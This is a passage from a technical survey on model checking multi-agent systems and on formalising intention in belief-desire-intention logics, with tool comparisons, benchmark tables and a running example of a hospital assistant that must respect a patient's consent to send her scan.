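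To model immediate delivery, the modeller rewrites the assistant's two rules so that r becomes true after grant or wait1 and false after withdraw or wait0, whatever the channel does. Both formulas are then true.

**Formulas.** Besides CTL and K, MCMAS has operators for what everybody in a group knows, for distributed and common knowledge, and for correct behaviour. It also supports alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which describes what agents can achieve. In ATL, ⟨⟨G⟩⟩F p means that the group G can eventually bring about p, whatever the other agents do.

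An ATL formula can be true because a winning choice exists, even if the agent cannot know which choice it is. An earlier *MCMAS* (Lomuscio and Raimondi, 2006) gives the example of a game with three cards, in which the ace beats the king, the king beats the queen and the queen beats the ace. The player and the environment receive one card each, and the player can then keep that card or change it. MCMAS finds that the player can always win, because one of the two choices always wins. MCMAS can also consider only strategies that make the same choice in states the player cannot tell apart, and then the player has no winning strategy. Ada's assistant needs the same restriction, because otherwise it would count as able to send at (1, 1) and hold back at (0, 1), although it cannot tell those two states apart.

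**Fairness.** A model of an unreliable channel usually includes runs in which the channel never delivers anything. A fairness condition excludes these runs from the check. It lists statements that must be true infinitely often in every run MCMAS considers. In the manual's version of the bit transmission protocol, the condition is that the channel works in both directions infinitely often. The formula stating that the sender is certain to find out eventually that the receiver knows the bit is true with this condition and false without it. Fairness would not help Ada's assistant, because a channel that always delivers eventually can still deliver too late, so (0, 1) remains reachable.

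To show that Kᵢ p is false at a state, MCMAS builds a counterexample by finding another reachable state that looks the same to agent i but where p is false. In Ada's case, it could give a run to (1, 1) and then point to (0, 1). MCMAS presents counterexamples as trees because a formula that mixes time and knowledge may need several branches.

Users can ask MCMAS to check a model for two mistakes. One is an integer variable that exceeds its declared range. MCMAS cuts such a value down to one within the range, which can make the model behave in ways the modeller did not intend. The other is a state with no successor, which breaks an assumption of the temporal algorithms.

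### MCK, Verics and MCTK

MCMAS uses the observational semantics. MCK, a checker from the University of New South Wales, lets the user choose how much an agent remembers. Its first release, also in 2003, offered the observational, clock and perfect recall semantics. UNSW's *MCK 1.1.0 User Manual* (2014) also describes an asynchronous form of perfect recall, in which an agent remembers the order of its observations but not how long each one lasted. With this form, an assistant that receives Ada's "yes" and then deletes it would still know her answer but not how long ago she gave it.

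MCK doesn't support every combination of memory and temporal logic. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi found that it allowed perfect recall for only one agent at a time. The choice of semantics also affects the modeller's work. In Huang and van der Meyden's MCK model of the muddy children puzzle, perfect recall let the children automatically remember which foreheads were muddy and what they had answered. With the clock semantics, the modellers had to add that memory to the model themselves, and the children then behaved in exactly the same way.

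MCK can also help turn a condition about knowledge into an ordinary program test. Al-Bataineh does this by guessing a test on the agent's variables and using MCK to check whether the test is true exactly when the agent has the knowledge. If not, MCK returns a counterexample, and the user improves the guess and tries again.

Verics instead uses bounded model checking. It explores only part of the model and translates the question into a propositional formula for a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make such a formula true. In outline, the solver searches for a violation within a fixed number of steps, and the user raises the number if it finds none. Two steps are enough to reach (0, 1), where the record is wrong. To show that the assistant lacks knowledge at (1, 1), the solver needs two runs, one to (1, 1) and one to (0, 1). Bounded model checking can find an error that occurs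 within a few steps without building the full set of reachable states, but finding no error within the bound does not prove that there is none beyond it. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi conclude from several comparisons that Verics and MCMAS have complementary strengths. They add that later tools have combined the two methods with good results.

MCTK adds knowledge operators to NuSMV, a well-established BDD-based checker for temporal logic. Users write models in NuSMV's language, which has no special constructs for agents' protocols. As of the 2017 comparison, MCTK did not support ATL or generate counterexamples for formulas about knowledge.

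### How large a model they can handle

Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi measured these tools on a 2.3 GHz AMD Phenom processor with 8 GB of memory, and stopped any run after 24 hours. In the muddy children puzzle, they used MCMAS to check whether every muddy child who claims to know is right. The check took half a second with 20 children, about seven minutes with 100 and 17 minutes with 120. A different variable order cut the time for 120 children to 13 minutes. There are more than 10³⁶ ways to put mud on 120 foreheads, so no checker could list them all.

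They used the dining cryptographers to compare MCMAS with MCK and MCTK. The formula expresses the protocol's privacy requirement: if cryptographer 1 did not pay, this diner learns whether anyone else at the table did, but not who. All three tools used the observational semantics. The times are in seconds:

| Cryptographers | MCMAS | MCK | MCTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.017 | 1.4 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 74.7 | 0.128 |
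| 20 | 0.667 | 47,937 | 34.8 |
| 30 | 1.5 | over 24 hours | 2.9 |
| 40 | 5.1 | over 24 hours | 20.8 |
| 50 | 13.4 | over 24 hours | 72.4 |
| 60 | 14.2 | over 24 hours | over 24 hours |

MCMAS was the fastest throughout, even though its models had more Boolean variables than the other tools' models. But its own developers ran the test, and they used a single puzzle with a very regular structure. The times are also erratic, as BDD times tend to be. MCTK took 35 seconds for 20 cryptographers and only 3 for 30. On a purely temporal formula about the same puzzle, NuSMV was faster than MCMAS with 150 cryptographers (397 seconds against 1,916) but slower with 200 (2,560 against 841).

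An early version of MCMAS reached its limit much more abruptly. In Lomuscio and Raimondi's tests on a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 with 1 GB of memory, it took 169 seconds for seven cryptographers and 28,788 seconds (about eight hours) for eight. The number of BDD nodes rose from about 170,000 to 12 million. The later version handled ten cryptographers in a tenth of a second, though on a faster machine and with a different encoding.

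Puzzles like these grow as identical agents are added, which suits BDDs. A software procurement case from a European research project is a better guide to practical use. In it, a client orders a system from several suppliers under contracts with penalties. The researchers wrote a compiler that translates WS-BPEL, an industrial language for combining web services, into ISPL. The model has about 10⁶ reachable states. One formula states that as long as the client keeps to the contract, the client knows that either the system is correctly installed or some penalty will apply. MCMAS checked this and other formulas in a few seconds. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi report no difficulty with similar business models of up to 10¹² states.

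These measurements are about a decade old, so they are weak evidence of how the tools would compare on current hardware. Speed is not a concern in Ada's case. Even a fuller model with several patients, recipients and message queues could be far smaller than the cryptographers' model, if the modeller keeps each queue short.

### Newer tools and current development

Imperial College London lists version 1.3.0 as the latest public release of MCMAS, which is still available to download. Two other tools, SMCDEL and VITAMIN, show the clearest signs of recent development.

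SMCDEL works with dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how events such as announcements change what agents know. The events appear in the formulas rather than as transitions between states. For example, [!ψ]φ means that if ψ is true, then φ is true after someone announces ψ. The model consists of a list of variables, a Boolean function θ that is true in exactly the possible states, and a list of the variables each agent can see. Announcing ψ replaces θ with θ ∧ ψ.

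In the muddy children puzzle with three children, the father's announcement that at least one child is muddy makes θ the function m₁ ∨ m₂ ∨ m₃, where m₁ means that child 1 is muddy. Child 1 sees only m₂ and m₃, and the formula for K reduces "child 1 knows m₁" to ¬m₂ ∧ ¬m₃, meaning that the other two are clean. When all three say that they don't know, this rules out the states with exactly one muddy child. "Child 1 knows m₁" now reduces to ¬(m₂ ∧ m₃), meaning that at least one of the others is clean. If children 1 and 2 are the muddy ones, both can therefore say in the second round that they know they are muddy.

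*Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles* (2023) extends SMCDEL with a variant of BDDs, and Behnke and colleagues mention further implementation work in 2025. They recommend describing a system directly in compact form, because listing every state first can use up the memory this form is meant to save. SMCDEL suits problems in which a few known announcements change what people know. An explicit transition system is a more natural model for Ada's case, because she can grant and withdraw consent indefinitely over an unreliable channel.

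VITAMIN is a response to the difficulty of working with older tools. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *VITAMIN*, say that MCMAS is hard to extend with new logics and lacks documentation for developers, and they make similar criticisms of STV, another checker for strategies. VITAMIN is written in Python, runs in a web browser, and keeps logics, models and checking algorithms in separate modules. It can guide a beginner through building a model by prompting for the agents, states and actions in turn.

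Ferrando and Malvone published no benchmarks, partly because VITAMIN could incorporate any rival's technique, so they would be comparing it with itself. That may be a fair point about the design, but it leaves users without figures for how large a model the program can handle. Their initial list of logics covers time and strategies but not knowledge. *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) adds a logic with real-time constraints and gives the total as 12, but still describes VITAMIN as a prototype.

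Researchers are also still proposing new ways to write the models. *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled by Epistemic Process Calculus* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a notation for communicating programs, gives an algorithm for checking ATL with the four knowledge operators, and applies the algorithm to one case study.

None of the published descriptions of MCMAS, MCK, Verics, MCTK, SMCDEL, STV or VITAMIN discussed here lists an operator for intention. SMCDEL can represent belief as well as knowledge, but *Knowledge vs Belief*, a guide to a Python interface for MCMAS, notes that ISPL has no belief operator. A modeller could give Ada's assistant a Boolean variable called intends_to_send, but MCMAS would treat it like any other variable. It would have no connection to the assistant's aims unless the modeller wrote one into the protocol and evolution rules.

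## Intention in belief-desire-intention logics

To write formulas about intention, a modeller first needs an account of what intentions do, because naming a variable `intends_to_send` does not give a program an intention. Most logicians have taken their account from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig survey the formal systems that followed in *BDI Logics* (2015). These systems differ in whether they define intention in terms of other attitudes or treat it as basic.

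### What an intention does

Bratman starts from the fact that people don't have time to work out the best action at every moment, so they decide some things in advance and rely on those decisions later. Someone who has decided to drive to Amsterdam tomorrow no longer needs to look at train timetables, but does need to decide things like when to leave. The decision also rules out any plan that conflicts with the trip. Bratman concludes that an intention involves a commitment that a desire lacks, and that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires.

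In Meyer and colleagues' summary, an agent abandons an intention only if it has achieved the intention, believes the intention is impossible to achieve, or has abandoned a larger intention that this one served.

The hospital's software assistant can illustrate how an intention differs from four related things:

- **Desire.** The assistant may want to send Ada's scan at once, to save time, and also want to wait until a radiologist has checked it. Desires can conflict like this, but it would be irrational to intend both.
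- **Goal.** Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat goals as chosen desires that are consistent with one another and that the agent believes it can achieve. The assistant may have the goal of getting the scan to the trial coordinator this week before it has committed itself to any way of doing so.
- **Plan.** For Bratman, a plan is an intention with more parts, and it usually leaves some details open. A stored procedure for encrypting and sending scans is a plan only in a weaker sense, because the assistant can store it without intending to use it on Ada's scan.
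- **Prediction.** The assistant may predict that sending the scan will slow the network for a minute. If the network stays fast, the assistant has no reason to try again.

### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals

Despite Bratman's conclusion, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, define intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action. Each possible world in their 1990 theory is a single line of events with only one future. Bel φ means that φ is true in every world compatible with the agent's beliefs. Pref φ means that φ is true in every world the agent has chosen from among those. With CTL's letters F, G and U, which need no A or E here, Meyer and colleagues give a slightly simplified version of the definition in three steps:

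1. **Achievement goal:** AGoal φ = Pref F φ ∧ Bel ¬φ. The agent prefers that φ come true and believes that it is false now.
2. **Persistent goal:** PGoal φ = AGoal φ ∧ (AGoal φ U (Bel φ ∨ Bel G ¬φ)). The agent will also keep this goal until it believes that φ is true or that φ will never be true.
3. **Intention:** Intend φ = PGoal φ ∧ Bel F (the agent performs some action that results in φ).

Let φ be "the coordinator has the scan". The assistant intends φ if it prefers φ to be true, believes φ is not yet true, expects to make φ true itself, and will not give up the goal early. The last condition depends on what actually happens later, so if a crash wipes the assistant's memory tomorrow and the goal disappears, the assistant does not intend φ today.

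Step 2 makes no mention of consent. If Ada withdraws, the assistant must keep its goal unless it concludes that the scan will never arrive. Cohen and Levesque's full definition has an extra condition ψ that also ends the goal:

PGoal φ = AGoal φ ∧ (AGoal φ U (Bel φ ∨ Bel G ¬φ ∨ ψ))

Meyer and colleagues illustrate ψ with a student who has forgotten the dormitory key and plans to climb the wall, but drops the plan when another student happens to open the door. In Ada's case, ψ can be "the assistant believes that Ada has withdrawn consent". The definition then allows the assistant to stop, but only because the modeller thought of this condition. Meyer and colleagues simplify the definition partly because an unspecified ψ makes it hard to prove anything general.

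Another difficulty arises if the assistant never gets a receipt. It may then believe that it will never find out whether the scan arrived, and so have a goal it expects never to be able to drop. Herzig and Longin, whose work Meyer and colleagues describe, change the achievement goal to Pref F Bel φ ∧ ¬Bel φ, so that the agent prefers to reach a point where it *believes* φ. An assistant that is sure it will never know cannot have this goal.

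### Rao and Georgeff's branching worlds

Rao and Georgeff follow Bratman more closely and make intention a basic operator, alongside belief and goal. They describe persistence in separate axioms, so an agent can intend something now even if it later drops the intention.

In their semantics, unlike that of interpreted systems, a world is a whole tree of time points, with one past and many possible futures. A situation is a pair (w, t) of a world and a time point. Each step in the tree is labelled with an event and whether it succeeded or failed, so a failed attempt to send the scan is different from no attempt.

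A model has a set W of worlds, a set T of time points and three relations B, G and I, for belief, goal and intention. Each is a subset of W × T × W, so which worlds are accessible can change over time. The truth clause for intention is

M, w, t ⊨ INTEND(φ) if and only if M, w′, t ⊨ φ for every world w′ with (w, t, w′) ∈ I.

The clauses for BEL and GOAL are the same, with B and G in place of I. Only worlds that contain the time point t can be accessible at t, a condition that *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities* (La Torre and Parlato, 2020) makes explicit in its semantics.

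Having several accessible worlds represents uncertainty, and having several branches within one world represents choice. Suppose that the assistant's record shows consent, but a notice of withdrawal may be in transit. A modeller could describe its position like this:

| World | Ada's consent | Futures in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ (belief) | stands | the assistant can send or wait in each round, and sending can fail |
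| b₂ (belief) | withdrawn | the same |
| i₁ (intention) | stands | the assistant sends successfully in this round or the next |
| i₂ (intention) | withdrawn | the same |

Goal worlds come between the belief worlds and the intention worlds, and each could keep all the paths on which the scan arrives this week. Let "sent" mean that the scan has reached the coordinator. This happens on every path in i₁ and i₂, so INTEND(AF sent) is true. BEL(AF sent) is false because b₁ includes a path on which the assistant waits forever. BEL(EF sent) is true because each belief world has a path on which the scan arrives. The assistant therefore intends to send the scan without believing that it will.

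This distinction solves the Little Nell problem, in which a rescuer intends to save a girl in mortal danger, is confident of succeeding, concludes that she will be safe, and so drops the intention. A careless formalisation allows this reasoning if each world has only one future. With branching futures, the rescuer believes only that there is a way to save her, and so has no reason to drop the intention.

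The assistant does not yet intend to send in this particular round, because its intention worlds also include waiting for one round. Rao and Georgeff's axiom linking intention to action applies only when the agent intends one immediate action e:

INTEND(does(e)) → does(e)

Here does(e) means that the agent attempts e next, whether or not it succeeds. Meyer and colleagues find this rather strict, because an agent might reasonably postpone an action it intends.

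INTEND quantifies over worlds, so it has the same idealisations as K. Agents intend every logical truth and the logical consequences of whatever they intend. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this.

### Realism constraints

Nothing so far connects the three relations, so an agent could intend what it believes impossible. Logicians prevent this with constraints called realism. The names vary, and Meyer and colleagues call the first constraint below "strong realism", while Rao and Georgeff call it "realism".

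| Constraint | Condition at each situation | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Realism (Cohen and Levesque) | every goal world is a belief world | BEL(φ) → GOAL(φ) |
| Strong realism (Rao and Georgeff) | every belief world has a goal world that is a sub-tree of it | GOAL(α) → BEL(α), for formulas α about options |
| Weak realism (Sadek) | at least one world is both a belief world and a goal world | BEL(φ) → ¬GOAL(¬φ) |

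The principle for strong realism covers formulas such as EF sent but not AF sent. Cutting branches from a tree can make AF sent true by removing the paths on which the assistant never sends. It can't make EF sent true, because it adds no paths, so if every goal world has a path to "sent", every belief world has one too.

Suppose the assistant believes that the hospital's backup will run at midnight. Under realism, it must also have this as a goal. Strong realism does not require this, because it allows extra goal worlds that are not sub-trees of any belief world, including worlds where the backup does not run. Allowing these extra worlds also lets Rao and Georgeff's agents foresee a side effect without intending it.

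But strong realism is restrictive when an agent is unsure of its options. If the assistant thinks the scan may have been permanently deleted, one of its belief worlds has no path to "sent", so it cannot have the goal EF sent. Weak realism permits the goal because it requires only one shared world. This seems a better fit for an assistant that has to try things to find out whether they work. Rao and Georgeff (1998) axiomatise a family of logics in *Decision procedures for BDI logics*.

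Rao and Georgeff link intentions to goals in the same way. Every goal world must have an intention world as a sub-tree, which gives INTEND(α) → GOAL(α) for the same formulas α.

The realism constraints and the rule about immediate actions allow the assistant to count as intending to respect Ada's consent when it lacks the information to do so. Suppose a modeller wants the assistant to intend to send the scan only if Ada consents. If i₁ stays as it is and i₂ is changed so that the assistant waits for ever, then INTEND(c → AF sent) and INTEND(¬c → AG ¬sent) are both true, where c is "Ada's consent stands". But the assistant has the same record in b₁ and b₂, so it cannot send in one and wait in the other.

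### When an agent may drop an intention

Rao and Georgeff define three commitment strategies, each an axiom that specifies how long an agent keeps an intention of the form INTEND(AF φ). Their "until", written W here, is weaker than CTL's. The formula p W q means that p holds until q becomes true, or forever if q never does.

| Strategy | INTEND(AF φ) implies | The agent keeps the intention until |
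|---|---|---|
| Blind | A[INTEND(AF φ) W BEL(φ)] | it believes φ |
| Single-minded | A[INTEND(AF φ) W (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(EF φ))] | it believes φ, or no longer believes φ is possible |
| Open-minded | A[INTEND(AF φ) W (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(EF φ))] | it believes φ, or no longer has φ as a goal |

Another axiom prevents procrastination by requiring the agent to drop its intention eventually. A blindly committed agent drops its intention to achieve φ only when it believes φ, so it must eventually believe φ. If its beliefs are true, φ will happen. Rao and Georgeff think this result is less useful than one would like, because the proof does not depend on whether the agent ever acts on its intentions.

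Now suppose that the assistant intends AF sent, and a notice arrives from which it learns that Ada has withdrawn her consent.

A blindly committed assistant can drop its intention only when it believes that the scan has arrived. The notice gives it no reason to believe this, so it has to keep the intention. If its beliefs are true and it does not procrastinate, the scan goes out on every path, including those where Ada never consents again.

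A single-minded assistant can drop the intention only if it stops believing EF sent. Withdrawing consent does not remove the file or break the connection, so if the assistant is still able to send, it must keep the intention. Blocking it from sending without a record of consent may not help, because Ada can grant consent again and the assistant could then send the scan, so EF sent is still true. The assistant would still intend to send it, and since agents plan how to achieve what they intend, it might start asking Ada to change her mind. It could drop the intention if withdrawal were final and it knew that sending was impossible.

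An open-minded assistant can drop the intention if EF sent is no longer one of its goals. But the axiom does not make withdrawal remove the goal. The modeller has to add a rule such as

AG(BEL(¬c) → ¬GOAL(EF sent))

This rule requires, rather than just permits, the assistant to drop the intention. If it still intended AF sent, it would also intend the weaker EF sent. EF sent would then have to be a goal, because the assistant's intentions must also be its goals, and the rule forbids that goal. If Ada later consents again, the assistant needs a new goal and a new intention. Rao and Georgeff's axioms cover keeping and dropping intentions but not forming them.

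Open-minded commitment with this rule therefore gives the right result, as does Cohen and Levesque's definition with a suitable ψ. However, the rule depends on what the assistant believes, so it has no effect while the notice is still in transit. Dropping an intention to send also does not prevent sending, because Rao and Georgeff allow agents to do things they do not intend. A designer who wants to ensure that the scan is not sent has to require that separately.

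### Where the intention relation comes from

The assistant's local states and the system's transitions determine the relation used to interpret K. INTEND is interpreted using the relation I, which nothing in a program determines.

Suppose two modellers describe the same assistant, which can send or wait whenever its record shows consent. One chooses intention worlds in which every path leads to sending, while the other chooses worlds that also include the paths on which the assistant waits forever. Both models can satisfy the realism constraints, but INTEND(AF sent) is true in the first and false in the second. The modellers cannot disagree in this way about whether the assistant knows that Ada consents.

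Wooldridge (2000) argues in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency* that a theory of agency must be computationally grounded if it claims to describe real systems. The knowledge operator K meets this requirement, but the intention operator INTEND does not. Practical BDI programs don't supply the accessibility relation that INTEND lacks. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) write in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* that the systems built on Rao and Georgeff's ideas store simple facts about the present and treat plans as means of reaching future states. These systems have no list of intention-accessible worlds that a model checker could inspect.

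Later work has only partly closed the gap. In *Observation-based Model for BDI-Agents*, Su, Sattar and colleagues represent an agent's intention by a set of runs of the system. The agent intends φ if φ holds wherever those runs pass through its present local state. The local state is grounded, but the modeller still chooses the runs. La Torre and Parlato require the modeller to supply a finite automaton for each of the belief, desire and intention relations. In their example, a robot can fetch beer or answer the door. The designers specify what it should want through the desire automaton, which moves it from a "high reward" world to a "low reward" one if it goes for another beer straight after the last.

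One reply is that a specification may legitimately stipulate such things. Cohen and Levesque present their principles as specifications for artificial agents as well as an approximate theory of human action. Rao and Georgeff (1995) recommend the three attitudes for designing complex software, such as air traffic systems. On this view, I records what the program is supposed to be committed to, and a check can find mistakes in the design before anyone builds it. For example, the case of Ada's withdrawal showed, without referring to any particular code, that single-minded commitment is unsuitable and that open-minded commitment needs an extra rule.

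The program's behaviour partly constrains which intentions a modeller can stipulate. If the model implies that the assistant intends to send the scan now, but the program waits, the model is wrong. This test applies only to immediate actions, so it can't settle the two modellers' disagreement, which is about an intention for the future.

The reply therefore works for designs. But if a hospital wants to know whether the program it already runs has dropped its intention to send Ada's scan, checking INTEND tests only the relation that the modeller wrote down. Someone would still have to show that this relation matches what the program stores and does, and Rao and Georgeff's semantics provides no way to do that.

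## Four ways to make intention checkable

A model checker can evaluate INTEND only if it has a finite description of what the agent intends. Researchers have taken that description from four places: automata written by the modeller, sets of runs tied to the agent's observations, the memory of the program that runs the agent, and the agent's behaviour.

### Checking BDI formulas on a finite model

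Rao and Georgeff's models can have infinitely many time points, and their accessibility relations can change at every one. La Torre and Parlato give finite descriptions of both. They represent each possible world as a Kripke structure, a transition system with finitely many labelled states. Following its transitions forever produces the world's tree of time points, in which each time point is a sequence of events. For each attitude, the modeller supplies an automaton that reads this sequence, and the state it ends in determines which worlds are accessible.

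Take the beliefs of their beer-fetching robot. It may be unsure whether there is any beer in the refrigerator and whether anyone is at the door, so there are four belief worlds with the same transitions but different labels. The belief automaton also has four states:

| What the robot has found out | Accessible belief worlds |
|---|---|
| nothing yet | all four |
| the doorbell has rung | the two with someone at the door |
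| the refrigerator has no beer | the two without beer |
| both | the one with someone at the door and no beer |

After opening the door, the robot is again unsure whether anyone is there. Once it finds that there is no beer, it believes this for the rest of the run, because nobody in the model restocks the refrigerator.

To check a formula, the algorithm combines the worlds and the automata into one graph, their synchronous product. Each vertex records three things:

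- the world in which the formula is being evaluated
- the current state of every world, or a blank if the events so far cannot happen in that world
- the current state of each of the three automata

A time edge represents one event and advances all the worlds and automata together. An attitude edge changes only the world in which formulas are evaluated, to one that the belief, desire or intention automaton currently makes accessible. The CTL labelling algorithm then needs only one new rule per attitude. For example, INTEND(φ) is true at a vertex if φ is true at the end of every intention edge leaving it. Since each vertex records a state for every world, the graph can grow exponentially with the number of worlds.

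The algorithm treats intention edges as another kind of transition. Su and colleagues mention that Klaus Schild had already used this idea in 2000, when he reduced some BDI logics to the mu-calculus, a general logic for graphs with several kinds of edge. Formulas in the mu-calculus describe what is true after edges of a given kind and express repetition through fixed points. For example, AG p picks out the largest set of states in which p is true and from which every time edge leads back into the set. INTEND(φ) needs no fixed point, because it only means that φ is true after every intention edge. Because of Schild's reduction, tools and results for the mu-calculus also apply to these BDI logics.

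La Torre and Parlato's prototype likewise uses an existing fixed-point solver based on BDDs. They ran it only on small benchmarks derived from the robot example, and each took less than a second. They worked out the robot's beliefs and desires in detail but only sketched its intentions, as extra worlds that refine the desire worlds by enforcing particular patterns of events. The tests therefore show that the algorithm runs, but not how it performs on a realistic set of intentions.

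The example also contains a mistake that is easy to make when the modeller writes the relations by hand. La Torre and Parlato report that one formula is true and another false:

- AG(BEL(beer) → EF fetch): whenever the robot believes there is beer, it can fetch some.
- AG(BEL(beer) → EG fetch): whenever the robot believes there is beer, it can keep fetching it at every step.

But in every state of the paper's belief automaton, at least one accessible world has no beer, so the robot never believes that there is beer. Under the paper's definitions, both formulas are true only because the condition before the arrow is never true.

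In Ada's case, a modeller could write an intention automaton with two states. In the first, the scan goes out in every accessible intention world, and in the second it goes out in none. Receiving a notice of withdrawal would switch the automaton to the second state. However, the framework doesn't limit the automaton to events that the assistant can observe. If the modeller made it switch when Ada withdraws, rather than when her notice arrives, the assistant would drop its intention before it could have found out that she had withdrawn.

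### Tying intentions to observations

Su and colleagues rule this out by making every attitude depend on the agent's local state. For each agent, they define three subsets of the system's runs. B contains the runs the agent considers possible, D the runs it desires, and I the runs in which it acts on its intentions. Every run in D must also be in B. Runs in I need not be in D or B, because an agent can carry out what it intends and still miss its goal, or end up in a situation it had thought impossible.

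Their smallest example is a robot in a room that is dirty or clean, and that stays clean once clean. B contains the runs in which the room starts dirty. D contains the runs in B in which the room eventually becomes clean. I contains only two runs, one in which the room starts dirty and is clean from the next step on, and one in which it is clean throughout. The robot therefore wants the room to be clean eventually, and intends to clean it immediately.

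An agent intends φ if φ holds wherever the runs in I pass through the agent's present local state. To check this, the modeller describes I with a smaller program, whose initial states and transitions are selected from the full system's. The checker then masks the variables that the agent cannot see, as it does for knowledge (K), but considers only the states that the smaller program can reach.

In the prototype's test case, two robots clean a grid of nine squares. The first searches for dirty squares and calls the second to help clean them. The first robot starts by believing that three particular squares are dirty, although one of them is clean. Su and colleagues checked whether this robot at some point intends to go to the clean square and later cleans it. The answer was no, because the robot finds out that the square is clean. The check took 0.60 seconds on a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4. Two other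 formulas, about beliefs and desires, were true and took 0.68 and 1.04 seconds to check.

If the agent reaches a local state that no run in I passes through, it counts as intending everything, including contradictions, because there is no run on which any statement could fail. To avoid this, Su and colleagues give each agent ranked lists of belief sets, desire sets and intention sets, and use the first set in each list that fits the agent's observations and the choices already made. Suppose the assistant's first intention set contains only runs in which Ada never withdraws. When a notice of withdrawal arrives, no run in that set fits, so the assistant switches to a second set, in which it waits.

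This approach prevents an intention from depending on anything the assistant could not have observed. In the prototype, though, the modeller writes separate modules for each agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and the checker does not extract them from an existing program.

### Checking the program that runs the agent

Programs in BDI languages already contain data structures called intentions, and a checker can inspect them directly. In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) describe MCAPL, a framework that does this for several languages, including their own, Gwendolen. MCAPL consists of the Agent Infrastructure Layer, a toolkit for writing interpreters in Java, and AJPF, a model checker that extends Java PathFinder, a checker for Java programs. AJPF runs the interpreter along every path that scheduling and random choices allow. It therefore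 checks the agent program itself, although someone still has to write a Java model of the agent's environment.

In this toolkit an intention is a stack of rows. Each row contains a deed that the agent plans to carry out, the event that prompted it, and a guard, which is a condition that must be true before the deed can go ahead. (A fourth entry records the values of variables.) An intention to deliver Ada's scan might look like this:

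| Event | Deed | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| new goal: scan delivered | adopt the goal of encrypting the scan | the assistant believes that Ada consents |
| new goal: scan delivered | send the scan | none |

The interpreter works from the top down. This assistant checks its belief about consent before encrypting the scan but not again before sending it. If a notice of withdrawal arrives during encryption, the assistant still sends the scan.

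AJPF's formulas combine operators for time with five operators that describe the agents and their environment:

| Formula | True if |
|---|---|
| B(a, f) | agent a believes f |
| G(a, f) | f is one of a's goals |
| I(a, f) | f is one of a's goals, and the interpreter has selected a plan that can achieve it |
| A(a, f) | the last action to change the environment was f, and a performed it |
| P(f) | f is true in the environment and agents can in principle perceive it |

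These operators cannot be nested, and f must be a simple statement, so a designer can't ask whether the assistant believes that Ada intends something, or whether it intends the compound "the scan is sent and Ada does not consent". The designer can still combine separate attitudes, as in I(assistant, sent) ∧ ¬B(assistant, consents).

One of the properties that Dennis and colleagues checked comes from a simple negotiation. A manager needs a task g done and asks other agents about it in turn. Agents volunteer if they are able to do the task, and the manager accepts the first offer. The property is

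eventually (I(agent2, g) ∨ I(agent3, g))

AJPF runs one agent through a full reasoning cycle at a time and then inspects the agents' data. The part in brackets is true if agent 2 or agent 3 now has g as a goal and has selected a plan for it. A counterexample would be a run in which this never happens. The check needed 79 states, as did the same formula with G in place of I. AJPF treats each attitude as a label that is true or false in a state, so the number of states depends mainly on the temporal part of the formula. A property of the form "always, if agent 2 has the goal, it eventually acts" needed 281 states.

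These numbers are tiny by the standards of MCMAS, but AJPF is slow because each transition can involve a lot of Java code. Dennis and colleagues also checked whether the first of two rubbish-collecting robots eventually intends to continue its search while believing that it is checking the grid. AJPF took nine hours to explore 23,655 states. An earlier method, which translated AgentSpeak programs into SPIN's input language, had checked the same property in 65 seconds, even though it generated 333,413 states.

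Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, therefore use AJPF only to build the state graph. It labels each state with the truth values of the attitudes that the formula mentions, then exports the graph to another checker. They tested this on a Gwendolen program that assigns positions to four satellites. The first property is that the program never believes something bad has happened. Each of the others adds an assumption, for instance that a satellite which has been told its position eventually takes it up. The times come from a 2.8 GHz laptop with 8 GB of memory:

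| Property | AJPF alone | AJPF builds the graph | SPIN checks it | Total with SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min 25 s | 5 min 17 s | 2 s | 5 min 19 s |
| 2 | 5 min 54 s | 5 min 50 s | 3 s | 5 min 53 s |
| 3 | 7 min 9 s | 6 min 28 s | 4 s | 6 min 32 s |
| 4 | 8 min 50 s | 7 min 34 s | 6 s | 7 min 40 s |
| 5 | 9 min 22 s | 8 min 27 s | 10 s | 8 min 37 s |
| 6 | ran out of stack memory | 8 min 51 s | 22 s | 9 min 13 s |

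For a single property the time saved is small, because nearly all the time goes into building the graph. The main benefit comes from reusing the graph for several properties. SPIN needed about 48 seconds to check all six properties, so building one graph and running six checks should take roughly ten minutes. AJPF alone took almost 37 minutes for the first five. All six properties concern beliefs, but intentions should take about as long to check because AJPF exports every attitude as a true-or-false label.

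Prism, a checker that calculates probabilities, can also analyse the graph. In one example, an unmanned aircraft takes evasive action whenever it believes a collision is possible, but its radar detects only 90 per cent of potential collisions. Prism confirmed that the probability of evasive action was 90 per cent. In a more complex model the figure fell to 30 per cent, because the aircraft sometimes landed or changed course on other instructions. A hospital could use the same method to calculate how often delayed notices would lead the assistant to send a scan without consent.

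Wooldridge, Fisher and colleagues developed a related system, MABLE, in 2002. MABLE is a fairly conventional programming language with added constructs for agents' beliefs, desires and intentions. Programmers can add claims about these attitudes to a program, and the system checks them with SPIN.

Bourahla and Benmohamed (2005), in *Model Checking Multi-Agent Systems*, use a similar language but construct possible worlds from the agents' programs. In their example, a sender passes on news only if it does not believe the receiver already has it. Each agent's program generates a world. Each state lists the attitudes that are true in it, and the states of another agent's world that are compatible with all of these attitudes are accessible from it. The modeller therefore does not have to write the accessibility relations separately, but the programmer still has to write statements that set the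 attitudes.

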